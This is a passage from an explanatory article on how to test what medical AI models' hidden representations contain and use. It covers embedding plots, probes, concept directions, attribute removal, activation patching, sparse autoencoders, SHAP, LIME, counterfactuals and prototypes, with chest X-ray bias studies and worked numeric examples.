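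They studied networks that detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They first resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. Otherwise, a difference between groups on the plot might only reflect a difference in age. They then plotted the last hidden layer with PCA and t-SNE, plotted the outputs as well, and coloured all the plots by disease, sex, race and age.

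Plots of the ordinary disease model showed no obvious pattern by sex or race in either the hidden layer or the outputs. They did show a pattern by age, with younger patients clustered where the model predicted no disease, as one would expect.

For comparison, Glocker and colleagues trained a second network to predict disease, sex and race together. Sex dominated the first principal component, disease separated best along the second, and race mostly along the third and fourth. Male and female patients were far apart, but in a different direction from the one that separated sick from healthy, and the disease outputs again had no obvious pattern by sex. The researchers take this as a sign that the disease predictions made little use of sex. If so, sex was like h3 in the invented model after h3's weight was set to zero.

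Since small shifts are easy to miss by eye, they added a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes the positions of two groups along one axis and finds the point where their cumulative shares differ most. If 60% of women and 45% of men lie to the left of some point, and the gap is nowhere larger, the test statistic is 0.15. Chance could easily produce a gap that size with 50 people in each group, but almost never would with 1,000 in each.

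Along the component that mainly encoded disease, almost no comparisons between sexes or racial groups were significant in either network. Tests on the outputs did find differences in Asian patients' scores for "no finding" and in Black patients' scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The model was also less accurate at detecting effusion in Black patients, even after resampling. The tests do not show why, and Glocker and colleagues say that they mean little without a full comparison of performance between groups.

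Their follow-up, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), did make that comparison. It examined a proprietary foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. Users could send the model images and receive representations but could not see its weights, so inspecting the representations was one of the few checks available.

The researchers made one comparison by sex and three by race on each of the three principal components that mainly captured disease. Ten of the twelve comparisons were significant for the foundation model, compared with four for the ordinary disease model from the earlier study. They then built disease detectors on top of the foundation model and measured performance as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Compared with the average over all groups, performance was 6.8–7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7–11.6%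 lower for Black patients on pleural effusion. Differences between groups were much smaller with the ordinary model, which also performed better overall.

This is close to the best evidence the method can provide. The plots and tests gave reason to suspect a problem, and the performance figures confirmed one for the same groups. Together, they still don't prove that the shifts in the representations caused the worse performance, since the two models also differ in many other ways.

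### When the recoloured plot shows no pattern

The ordinary disease model in those two studies encodes information about patients' sex, even though the plots have no visible pattern by sex and tests on the first four components found no significant difference between men and women (p-values from 0.15 to above 0.99). When Glocker and colleagues kept the hidden layers fixed and trained a new output layer to predict sex, it reached an AUROC above 0.90.

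Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found the same thing across six models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. These models learn to give a chest X-ray and its written report similar representations. The paper's PCA plots, which are of the model MedImageInsight, show no clear pattern by sex, race or age. Sourget and colleagues remark that one might conclude from them that the information is absent.

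They then trained three kinds of small classifier, or probe, to predict each attribute from the image representations. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Sex, weighted sum | Sex, nearest neighbours | Sex, small network | Race, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Biovil | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Biovil-t | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
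| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

MedImageInsight's PCA plot shows no visible pattern by sex, even though a direction in the hidden space separates men from women almost perfectly, because that direction is not one of the two plotted.

For MedCLIP, a weighted sum predicts sex little better than guessing while a small network reaches 0.94, so the representation must encode sex in combinations of numbers. Suppose women have the values (2, 1) or (−2, −1) equally often on two components, and men have (2, −1) or (−2, 1) equally often. The two sexes then have the same distribution on each component, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each one would find nothing. A scatter plot of both components would still show the difference. But if the pattern depended on the signs of three components in the same way, a scatter plot of any two would show complete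 overlap.

Scanner effects can also go unnoticed. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and made UMAP plots of several foundation models' representations. The dots clustered by scanner rather than specimen, except with UNI, whose plot looked unaffected.

They also used each model to predict a mutation and measured how much the prediction for one specimen varied between scanners, as a share of its average size. The five models they tested ranged from 0.324 to 0.450, with UNI at 0.401. Only the scanner differed between those images, so it must have changed the predictions, whatever the plot looked like.

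Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, show how a plot can miss differences between scanners. They scanned 480 regions of tissue on five scanners and computed representations with a network trained on everyday images. On an ordinary UMAP plot, the scanners overlapped heavily. When they instead plotted how each image differed from a reference scanner's image of the same tissue, the images separated easily by scanner. Two pieces of tissue usually differ far more than two scans of one piece, so the ordinary plot mostly shows differences in tissue. Few hospitals scan every slide twice, but rescanning a few dozen would be enough to try this.

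Colouring the plot by the wrong attribute is another way to miss a fault. Sourget and colleagues also tested their models on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It is usually treated with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a model that detects drains will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the patients with pneumothorax had drains than when they did not, on an adjusted precision-recall score that reflects how many false alarms a model raises in finding the true cases. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, could hardly detect pneumothorax.

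Larger collapses are easier to see and more likely to need a drain, so the shortcut may not account for the whole gap. Still, colouring the plot by sex, race and age would not have revealed the problem. Finding it required someone who knew enough about treating collapsed lungs to suspect the drains, and someone to label the images.

Visible clustering by sex or hospital is a good reason to run a test, but a plot without it doesn't rule out a problem. When a paper reports no such clustering, a reviewer should ask how well a small network can predict the attribute from the full representations. If it predicts the attribute well, the information is present, though the model may not use it. Reviewers should also ask for performance in each group and, where possible, at a hospital that supplied no training data, since these results can reveal a shortcut based on an attribute that nobody thought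 to colour the plot by.

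## Testing whether the model uses what the plot shows

An attribute's prominence on a plot does not show whether the model's predictions depend on it. The predictions can depend on attributes that the plot leaves out, and the most prominent attribute may have no effect on them.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two numbers for each patient. One measures how ill the patient is, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other marks the hospital: 5 for hospital A and −5 for hospital B. The hospitals have equally many patients, and these are equally ill on average. The output step computes

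z = −2 + 1.5 × illness + 0 × hospital

and converts z into a risk as in the invented model. The hospital number accounts for 96% of the variance, so a PCA plot shows two groups far apart, one for each hospital. The predictions ignore it completely.

Now let illness have a standard deviation of 5, let the hospital number be only 0.1 or −0.1, and change the weights:

z = −2 + 0.1 × illness + 15 × hospital

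When the plot is drawn to scale, the two hospitals' groups of patients are 0.2 apart in a cloud about 20 wide, so their dots overlap. Yet the hospital now affects the prediction more than the illness does.

| | Large hospital number, zero weight | Small hospital number, large weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's share of the variance | 96% | 0.04% |
| PCA plot coloured by hospital | Two separate groups | One mixed cloud |
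| Risk of a patient at hospital A | 38% (illness = 1) | 38% (illness = 0) |
| Risk of an equally ill patient at hospital B | 38% | 3% |

In a real representation of 128 numbers, patients would vary more along many other directions than along this one, so a two-axis plot would omit it.

In *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes*, Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2018) found a similar contrast in patient records. They trained an autoencoder on the notes of 24,650 intensive-care patients and fed its representations to six separate classifiers. Three predicted death within different periods, and the others predicted main diagnosis, main procedure and sex. To find out what the representations contained, they measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed each word. It reconstructed rare misspellings such as "contbributing" best and common words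 such as "stent" and "bleed" worst. To find out what the classifiers used, they calculated how much each output changed with a small change in each input word. The influential words were mostly common and sensible, such as "vasopressin" and "dopamine" (both drugs that raise blood pressure) for death in hospital.

Part of this contrast may come from the measurement. A rare word is missing from almost every record, so a network that always guesses zero for it will have a tiny average error. The finding that the influential words hardly overlapped between tasks is harder to explain away. All six classifiers took the same representations as input, so a t-SNE plot of those representations would be the same for all six and could not show what any particular classifier used.

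### Turning a plot into a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition. A striking picture can make people feel that they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Their main recommendation is to state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and they show how to strengthen a poor one in stages. Their example concerns neurons that respond to a particular feature, but the stages adapt easily to DeepOSSA, the bone cancer model:

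| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | The representations are clinically meaningful. |
| Weak | Patients with metastases form a cluster. |
| Average | Removing the information about metastases from the representation will lower the AUROC. |
| Strong | Removing it will lower the predicted risk of patients with metastases, by more than removing a random direction with the same variance, and by different amounts in patients with and without surgery. |

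No result could refute the very weak version. The weak version could be refuted, but even if it holds, the cluster might not affect any prediction, as with the large hospital number above. Most papers that rely on embedding plots stop at this stage. The strong version would test Zhu and colleagues' claim that their network captures how metastasis and surgery interact. If metastasis changed the network's predicted log-odds of death by the same amount with and without surgery, that would count against the claim.

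Leavitt and Morcos describe a case where a neuron tracked a feature but the network did not depend on that neuron to detect it. Researchers found a single neuron in a text-predicting network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When others later switched it off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. In their own experiments, Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks to have fewer neurons that respond to one class. The networks still worked and sometimes performed better.

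*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the standard more specific by requiring that a falsifiable claim about a fault inside a model have a stable unit to intervene on, a predicted effect and clear criteria for success or failure. It finds that methods based on interventions come closer to meeting these requirements than others but still often fall short. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on psychology's replication crisis, to which psychologists responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple comparisons and preregistered hypotheses. A developer who tries twenty clinical attributes and reports the one that lines up with the plot needs the same safeguards.

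The available tests run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Probe | Separation, for the attribute probed |
| Description of a region in clinical terms | Similarity |
| Anchor direction with tests of association | Similarity |
| Concept direction with gradients | Use, for small changes |
| Removal of an attribute | Use, if the output step stays the same |
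| Replacement of hidden values | Use, and part of a claim of reasons |

### Probes and control tasks

Probes can find information that a plot doesn't show, as they did with patients' sex in chest X-rays, but they cannot show that the model uses it. In the example with two numbers, a probe would identify the hospital perfectly even in the case where the hospital has no effect on the risk.

A probe's score can also be misleading about what is present, because the probe does some learning of its own. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked with language, where a typical probe predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The representation should not contain these labels, so a probe that gets them right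 must have learned them itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that probes based on weighted sums were more selective than small networks of similar accuracy. This complicates the choice of probe for medical data, because a small network can find information that a weighted sum misses, as it did with MedCLIP, but it can also learn more of the task itself instead of relying on the representation.

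Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve one is to memorise the words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This low selectivity contradicted the paper's other evidence, which suggested that this probe did the least learning of its own. The likely reason is that representations encode which word they belong to, so even random labels can be recovered from them.

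For clinical data, a more useful control preserves the link between the labels and a known confounder but removes the labels' other links to the data. Suppose two equally large hospitals have sepsis rates of 60% and 10%. A sepsis probe that recognised only the hospital would have an AUROC of 0.77. To find this baseline, the developer shuffles the sepsis labels among the patients within each hospital and trains a second probe on them. If the real probe scores 0.80, only 0.03 of that reflects information about sepsis beyond the hospital. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on language models, shuffling labels among hidden states from the same position in the text. All 50 of its main probes have a higher AUROC than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

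### Describing regions of the map

A clinician who sees two clusters wants to know how the patients in them differ. Nauta, van Putten and colleagues built a tool for this, InterVENE, which they describe in *Interactive Explanations of Internal Representations of Neural Network Layers*. The user draws a loop around each of two groups on a UMAP plot, and the tool trains a small decision tree to tell the groups apart using the patients' input data. People can read the tree because it is a short series of yes-or-no questions.

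In a study of 518 patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, a network predicted each patient's neurological outcome from 42 measurements of brain activity, with an AUROC of 0.88. A plot of the network's patient representations had one cluster of patients with a predicted poor outcome and another with a predicted good one. A decision tree assigned 91.3% of patients to the right cluster, and its first split was on bursts of activity between periods of silence. A neurologist found this plausible because that pattern is typical of an inactive brain. The poor-outcome cluster had two parts, which another tree separated with similar accuracy by the skewness of the signal. The neurologist could not see that difference in the recordings.

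The trees describe the patients in each cluster but do not show which measurements the network relied on. When several measurements rise and fall together, a tree can use any of them. Nauta and colleagues inadvertently demonstrate this with a second tree, trained on 11 measurements that are easier for neurologists to read. Shannon entropy, a measure of the signal's irregularity, ranked highest, which agrees with earlier research. But these 11 measurements were not the network's inputs, so the tree cannot show that the network used them.

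Two other parts of the study are stronger. The plots of the two hidden layers looked alike, which suggested that one layer was nearly redundant. Nauta and colleagues tested this prediction, which could have failed, by training a network with a single hidden layer. It misclassified 120 patients instead of 111. The researchers also looked at patients who recovered although the network had confidently predicted a poor outcome, a dangerous error if doctors withdraw treatment. No tree could separate these patients from those for whom the same prediction was correct. Nauta and colleagues concluded that the measurements may be too similar for a safe prediction, and suggested a third category for such patients. However, only one neurologist and one machine learning expert evaluated the tool.

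*DimVis* (Salmanian, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tree with an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It compares a selected cluster with the rest of the data. As published, DimVis projects the input data, not a network's hidden layer, so it describes a dataset rather than a model.

Their main example also shows how an accurate description can mislead. In data on 768 women tested for diabetes, one cluster had two parts. The boosting machine identified the left part with perfect precision and recall, and the two parts differed mainly in skin thickness. An imaginary physician in the paper concludes that skin thickness explains the split. But many patients in the right part had a recorded thickness at or near zero, which is physically impossible, so the split may reflect missing measurements.

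### Concept directions and anchor directions

Another approach is to find a direction in the hidden space that corresponds to a clinical concept, such as infection. Users supply examples of patients with and without the concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction that best separates their representations. This direction is called a *concept activation vector*.

Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, applied the method to a network that predicts kidney injury 48 hours ahead in intensive care. They kept three questions apart. Does the network encode the concept? Is it present in this patient at this moment? Does it influence the prediction? They answered the last one with *conceptual sensitivity*:

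sensitivity = ∇h · v

Here v is the unit-length concept direction, and ∇h lists how fast the predicted risk rises with each number in the hidden layer. The formula gives the change in risk for a small step in the concept's direction. In the two-number example, the same calculation on z gives 0 for the large hospital number and 15 for the small one. But the 15 is for a full-unit step, and the two hospitals are only 0.2 apart, so a reader also needs to know how much patients differ along the direction.

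Mincu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which they knew which concept affected which outcome, and it gave the right answers. On real records the results varied:

| Concept | Did the network encode it? | Did it influence the predicted risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury itself (a check on the method) | Yes | Yes, clearly |
| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Yes (AUROC 0.69 to 0.73) | Yes |
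| Anti-inflammatory drugs that can harm the kidneys | Yes, but less clearly | Slightly, with no clear pattern |
| Sex | Not significantly (AUROC 0.45 to 0.62) | Not established |

The network encoded the anti-inflammatory drugs but hardly responded to them, which illustrates the difference between containing information and using it. However, Mincu and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they found may not have represented the drugs properly. They also warn against taking the result for sex as evidence that the model ignores it, since the examples may have been too varied or from the wrong period.

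Choosing the examples is the weak point of this method. If patients on antibiotics tend to have fevers, drips and longer stays, the direction will capture those too. Mincu and colleagues matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay and death in hospital, but they acknowledge that other confounders could remain and that users might adjust the examples until the expected concept appears. The usual summary score is the share of patients whose predicted risk would rise with the concept. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) points out that this ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises everybody's risk by a hundredth of a percentage point gets a perfect score.

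*A General Framework for Visualizing Embedding Spaces of Neural Survival Analysis Models* proposes something similar for survival models. An *anchor direction* is the average representation of a cluster, or of patients who share a concept, minus the average representation of all patients. Each patient gets a value between −1 and 1 for how closely their direction from the overall average matches the anchor direction. This gives an axis with a meaning, unlike the axes of a t-SNE plot, and the developer can compare positions along it with the original inputs.

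Chen applied this to a neural survival model for 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients. Patients farther along one cluster's direction were older, had more additional illnesses, more often had metastatic cancer and had shorter predicted survival. In chi-squared tests of each input against position along the direction, cancer had the smallest p-value (p ≈ 10⁻²²⁵), followed by age (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁵), and serum sodium had the largest (p = 0.06). Chen trained the model, found the directions and ran the tests on separate groups of patients. A test on the same patients who defined a cluster would find differences too easily.

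The tests establish which inputs vary along the direction, but not which inputs the model uses. In the example with the large hospital number, a chi-squared test would give the hospital a tiny p-value although its weight is zero. Chen adds that testing inputs one at a time misses interactions between them. The framework also plots the predicted survival curves along each direction, which connects the direction to the output, but predicted survival might vary along it only because illness does. The sensitivity along the same direction would be easy to calculate as well.

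### Removing an attribute from the representation

If a model relies on some piece of information, removing it should change the predictions. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, removed age, sex and race from the representations of chest X-rays. Their method predicts every number in the representation from these attributes with a linear regression and keeps only what is left over:

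corrected E = E − X(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE

Each row of E is one scan's representation, and each row of X contains the age, sex and race of the patient scanned. In the example with two numbers, removing the hospital this way would set the hospital number to zero for everybody.

For the Google foundation model that Glocker and colleagues had also studied, a probe's AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, which is no better than guessing. The PCA plots changed much less. The directions of greatest variance and the general structure stayed the same, although men and women lined up more closely. The average AUROC for detecting 14 findings fell only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.778, and for one model on another dataset, performance improved slightly.

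Weber and colleagues also measured how strongly the detectors' scores varied with the attributes. Before the correction, ten extra years of age raised the predicted odds of fluid around the lungs by about 52%, and the odds for Black patients were about half those for White patients. Afterward, every coefficient was exactly zero with a p-value of 1. As they acknowledge, the method guarantees this result, because the residuals of a linear regression have no linear relationship with the attributes, and neither does any weighted sum of them.

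The coefficients before the correction are not evidence that the detector uses age either. Older people more often have fluid around their lungs, so a detector that used only the fluid would also give them higher scores.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the original detector used the removed information, because Weber and colleagues trained new detectors on the corrected representations. The small loss in performance shows that a detector can do without that information, but the original one may still have used it. To find out, a developer would keep the original output step and feed it the corrected representations. Doing this for the large hospital number would change no risk, while doing it for the small one would change the risks of 38% and 3% in the table to 12%.

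Even that test can give the wrong result when the attribute is related to illness. Suppose the patients at hospital A are sicker, with an average illness of 0.5, compared with −0.5 at hospital B. Removing everything that the hospital predicts then also removes this difference in illness. In the case with the large hospital number, z would fall by 0.75 for every patient at hospital A, although the model gives the hospital no weight.

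The method removes only linear information, so a small network might still recover some information that a weighted sum cannot. Performance still differed between groups after the correction, though most differences became smaller. For example, one group's shortfall in detecting fluid fell from 12.5% to 7.8%.

### Changing hidden values directly

The most direct test changes a hidden value and runs the rest of the network. *Ablation* sets the value to zero, and *activation patching* replaces it with the value from another patient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes activation patching as the basic tool for causally testing an idea about how a network works.

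Patients A and C of the invented model have risks of 71% and 10%. To find out which hidden number accounts for the difference, copy A's values into C's representation one at a time:

| Value copied from A | C's new representation | z | Risk | Share of the difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 1.5) | −2.25 | 10% | 0% |
| h1 | (2.5, 0, 1.5) | 0.75 | 68% | 95% |
| h2 | (0, 1, 1.5) | −1.35 | 21% | 29% |
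| h3 | (0, 0, 0) | −3 | 5% | −24% |

The number h1, roughly "signs of severe infection", accounts for nearly all of the difference. The shares add up to 100% because the last step is a weighted sum.

In earlier layers they usually won't. Suppose a later layer raised the risk only if h1 and h2 were both above zero. Copying either one alone into C's representation would change nothing, and a developer might conclude that neither matters. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026) found this problem in a circuit of the language model GPT-2. Some components looked unimportant and others looked more important than they were, because their effects depended on the state of other components. They prove that the problem is negligible when the network behaves almost like a weighted sum between the two states, and they recommend reporting the interactions instead of trying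 to eliminate them. Testing an interaction such as the one between metastasis and surgery in DeepOSSA would require patching both together.

Patching can also create representations that no patient could have. In C's second row in the table, h1 is 2.5, which requires lactate of at least 2, but h3 is 1.5, which requires lactate of −0.5 or lower. A trained network may respond strangely to such a combination, and its response would reveal little about real patients. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists this among the method's main risks, along with changing several correlated variables at once and drawing conclusions from a narrow set of cases. It recommends patching unrelated values as a control. Leavitt and Morcos caution that a network trained with a neuron in place may fail when that neuron is ablated, even if it could have learned the task equally well without it.

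When patching passes these controls, it is good evidence for a claim of use. It can also support part of a claim of reasons, because it applies to one patient at a time. But the result above explains C's lower risk in terms of h1, and a doctor would want an explanation in terms of lactate and sepsis. The formula for h1 provides that explanation in the invented model, but most hidden numbers in a trained network have no such simple meaning.

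### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find units that do have one. *Glyph* (2026), a system for analysing clinical data, starts from the problem that each number in a representation typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts. It trains a second network to rewrite the representation as a combination of 8,192 features, of which only a few can be active for any one sample:

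representation ≈ constant + Σ activation × feature direction

Allowing only a few features to be active encourages each one to represent a single concept, but does not guarantee it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the resulting features as a set of linear probes without known labels. They could help find confounders that nobody thought to look for, although the list of features may be incomplete, according to the same paper.

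Medical researchers published many such studies in 2025 and 2026, and these checked different things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) examined how much information from the original representations the sparse features keep. The features reproduced up to 94.1% of the variance in those representations, and new classifiers using only ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance. A language model then named the features. The classifier results are evidence that a few features contain much of the useful information, but an existing classifier may use other parts of the representation.

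*ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of heart tracings, adds two requirements. A single feature should be enough to pick out a clinical concept, and a second sparse autoencoder with a different random seed should find the same features. A named feature that disappears with a new seed may come from the method rather than the clinical model.

Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, catalogued 7,712 features of a model that learns from people's disease histories. Some reflected clinical patterns, and others, like the structure in Delphi-2M's map, reflected how the data had been recorded. To check whether a feature did more than copy a diagnosis code, they compared it with a baseline for people with the same diagnoses.

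They also connected the features to a classifier. When a classifier takes a weighted sum of the representation, this requires only multiplication. Substituting the formula above into the weighted sum gives

z ≈ constant + Σ activation × (classifier weights · feature direction)

so the term in brackets is the weight that the classifier effectively gives each feature. A feature at right angles to the classifier's weights has no effect, however often it is active. This gets from presence to use without retraining anything, as long as the sparse autoencoder reproduces the representation closely.

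Other researchers change the features and measure how the output changes. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of everyday images, setting the most active features to zero sharply reduced accuracy. This confirms that the features matter as a group, but not that any one of them is named correctly. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) studies models that write radiology reports. It screens features one at a time on 100 held-out examples, alters the selected ones and scores the new reports with several automatic quality measures.

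*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the most relevant application, a classifier for collapsed lungs whose positive training cases all have a chest drain. For each feature, an AI agent receives a row of X-rays with the most active areas highlighted and judges whether they show the disease or something else, such as a tube, a text marker or the patient's position. The agent judges only what each feature responds to. Switching off the features that respond to drains tests whether the classifier uses them. If it relied on them, its scores should fall sharply for patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, and barely change for patients without a drain.

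## Explaining a single prediction by other methods

Suppose a model gives a patient a 45% risk of death and the doctor wants to know why. An embedding plot shows where the patient's dot lies, but not how much of the 45% comes from the patient's lactate or age. Several other methods try to give such reasons, and they need the same scrutiny as the plots.

One review gives a rough idea of how often researchers use these methods. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, examined 121 studies and found that 61 used at least one explanation method. Feature importance appeared in 45 studies, SHAP in 9, counterfactuals in 3, and attention and LIME in one each. Feature importance usually ranks the inputs across all patients, so most of these studies did not explain any individual prediction.

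SHAP is by far the most common method in health-record studies that explain a finished model. In *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024) found that 63 of 76 such studies used SHAP, 8 used LIME and one used counterfactuals.

### Dividing the risk among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk.

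For the patient with the 45% risk, suppose the model has only two inputs. With neither known, the prediction is the average risk, 0.10. With only lactate known it is 0.30, with only age known it is 0.15, and with both it is 0.45. How much each input adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Age, then lactate | 0.30 | 0.05 |
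| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The average risk (0.10) and the SHAP values for lactate (0.25) and age (0.10) add up to the prediction, 0.45. Lactate alone would add 0.20 and age alone 0.05, or 0.25 in all, but together they add 0.35. The extra 0.10 comes from an interaction between them. SHAP splits it equally, so a doctor who sees only the final values cannot tell that the interaction existed.

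With M inputs, the formula for input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. Each added input doubles the number of sets, so 20 inputs give more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcuts assume the inputs are independent. The calculation is easier for models built from decision trees. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) found that the tree version of SHAP reproduced a random forest's scores exactly.

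A network needs a value for every input, so calculating Shapley values requires a rule for handling inputs treated as unknown. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee first defined v(S), the value assigned to a set S of known inputs, as the average prediction given the values of those inputs. Another option is to fill in the unknown inputs with values from randomly chosen patients.

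The choice matters when inputs are correlated. Imagine a model that gives a risk of 0.50 if lactate is high and 0.10 if it is normal, and ignores blood pressure. A quarter of patients have high lactate, and exactly the same patients have low blood pressure. The average risk is 0.20, and the SHAP values for a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure are:

| Treatment of unknown inputs | Lactate | Blood pressure |
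|---|---|---|
| Average over patients who share the known values | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fill in from random patients | 0.30 | 0 |

The first method gives half the credit to an input that the model doesn't use. The second correctly gives that input no credit, but it has to run the model on patients with low blood pressure and normal lactate, and there are none in the data. A more complicated network might make strange predictions for such patients. Both rows add up to 0.30, so we can't use the sum to tell which division is better, though people often cite it as SHAP's great advantage. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies significantly between definitions of this kind, and that some can produce explanations that contradict established knowledge. A paper that uses SHAP should therefore state how it treated unknown inputs and which patients it used as the reference.

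*Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) describes how LIME makes many randomly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

LIME can help investigate a mistake. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a 2026 review, describes a high-risk patient whom a model had rated as low risk. LIME indicated that the model had given too much weight to a normal resting heart tracing and too little to a raised level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. But LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the patient's data, so a second run on the same patient can give a different explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* calls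 this a serious limitation for clinical decisions. In Qureshi and colleagues' comparison, LIME's explanations were simpler than SHAP's but matched the model less closely.

### Finding the smallest change that alters the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the patient's data that would move the prediction across some threshold. The software usually searches for the smallest such change. Patient A of the invented model has a risk of 71%, and if the hospital's threshold is 50%, any of these changes would bring the risk down to it:

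| Change to patient A's record | Distance from the original record |
|---|---|
| Lower lactate from 2 to 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Lower age from 0 to −1 | 1 |
| Delete the mention of a ventilator | 1 |
| Lower lactate to 1.52 and age to −0.36 | 0.6 |

The last change is the smallest, but patients cannot become younger, and deleting a word from their notes does not treat them. Developers therefore need to specify which inputs the software may alter. Some methods also steer the search towards realistic patients. One that Di Martino and Delmastro describe finds the nearest cases with the desired label in a network's hidden space, averages their representations, and pulls the altered record towards that average.

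Counterfactuals are easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the altered record. But people can misread them. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) tested statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" on ten clinicians, and one comment praised them as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". The statement describes only how the model's prediction would change, and Caterson and colleagues warn that mistaking counterfactuals for causes is a clear risk in healthcare.

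### Similar patients and prototypes

A doctor may want to see earlier patients with similar representations in the model, rather than a change to the record. Showing these patients is the closest alternative to an embedding plot. The developer measures the distance from the current patient's representation to every stored one, and retrieves the records and outcomes of, say, the ten nearest patients.

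Retrieval uses every dimension of the hidden space, so it finds the true nearest neighbours even when the projection has scattered them. The distances also show when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, even if t-SNE might have placed that patient inside a cluster. Retrieval can handle new patients directly, whereas standard t-SNE has to recalculate the map to add one. The doctor can also read the records of the retrieved patients. If the model predicts a 71% risk but only two of the ten nearest patients died, the doctor has good reason to be cautious.

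However, the neighbours may be alike only in the model's representation. Suppose patient D has a lactate of 2.5, no sepsis code, an age one standard deviation above average and no mention of a ventilator. The invented model gives D the same representation as patient A, (2.5, 1, 0). Retrieval would return D as a perfect match for A, although the two differ in all four inputs. The model must give both patients a risk of 71%, but a doctor looking for precedents would be unlikely to choose D.

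Retrieval can also match patients on information that the model doesn't use. In the earlier example, where the hospital number is large but its weight is zero, a patient's nearest neighbours would all come from the same hospital. If the model's last step is a weighted sum, multiplying each hidden number by its weight before measuring distances solves this problem.

Prototype models compare the input with stored examples as part of making a prediction. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, describes one called CIPL, which scores each position in a chest X-ray by its similarity to stored examples of each disease. After every round of training, CIPL matches each example to the nearest real patch from a training image. Its average AUROC over 14 findings was 0.828, compared with 0.805 to 0.807 for an ordinary network with the same underlying design.

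Because the similarities produce the score, they are part of the reason for it, unlike neighbours looked up afterwards. The radiologist still has to work out why the network rated two patches as similar. CIPL chooses its prototypes using disease labels that software extracted from radiology reports, so errors in those labels can affect the examples.

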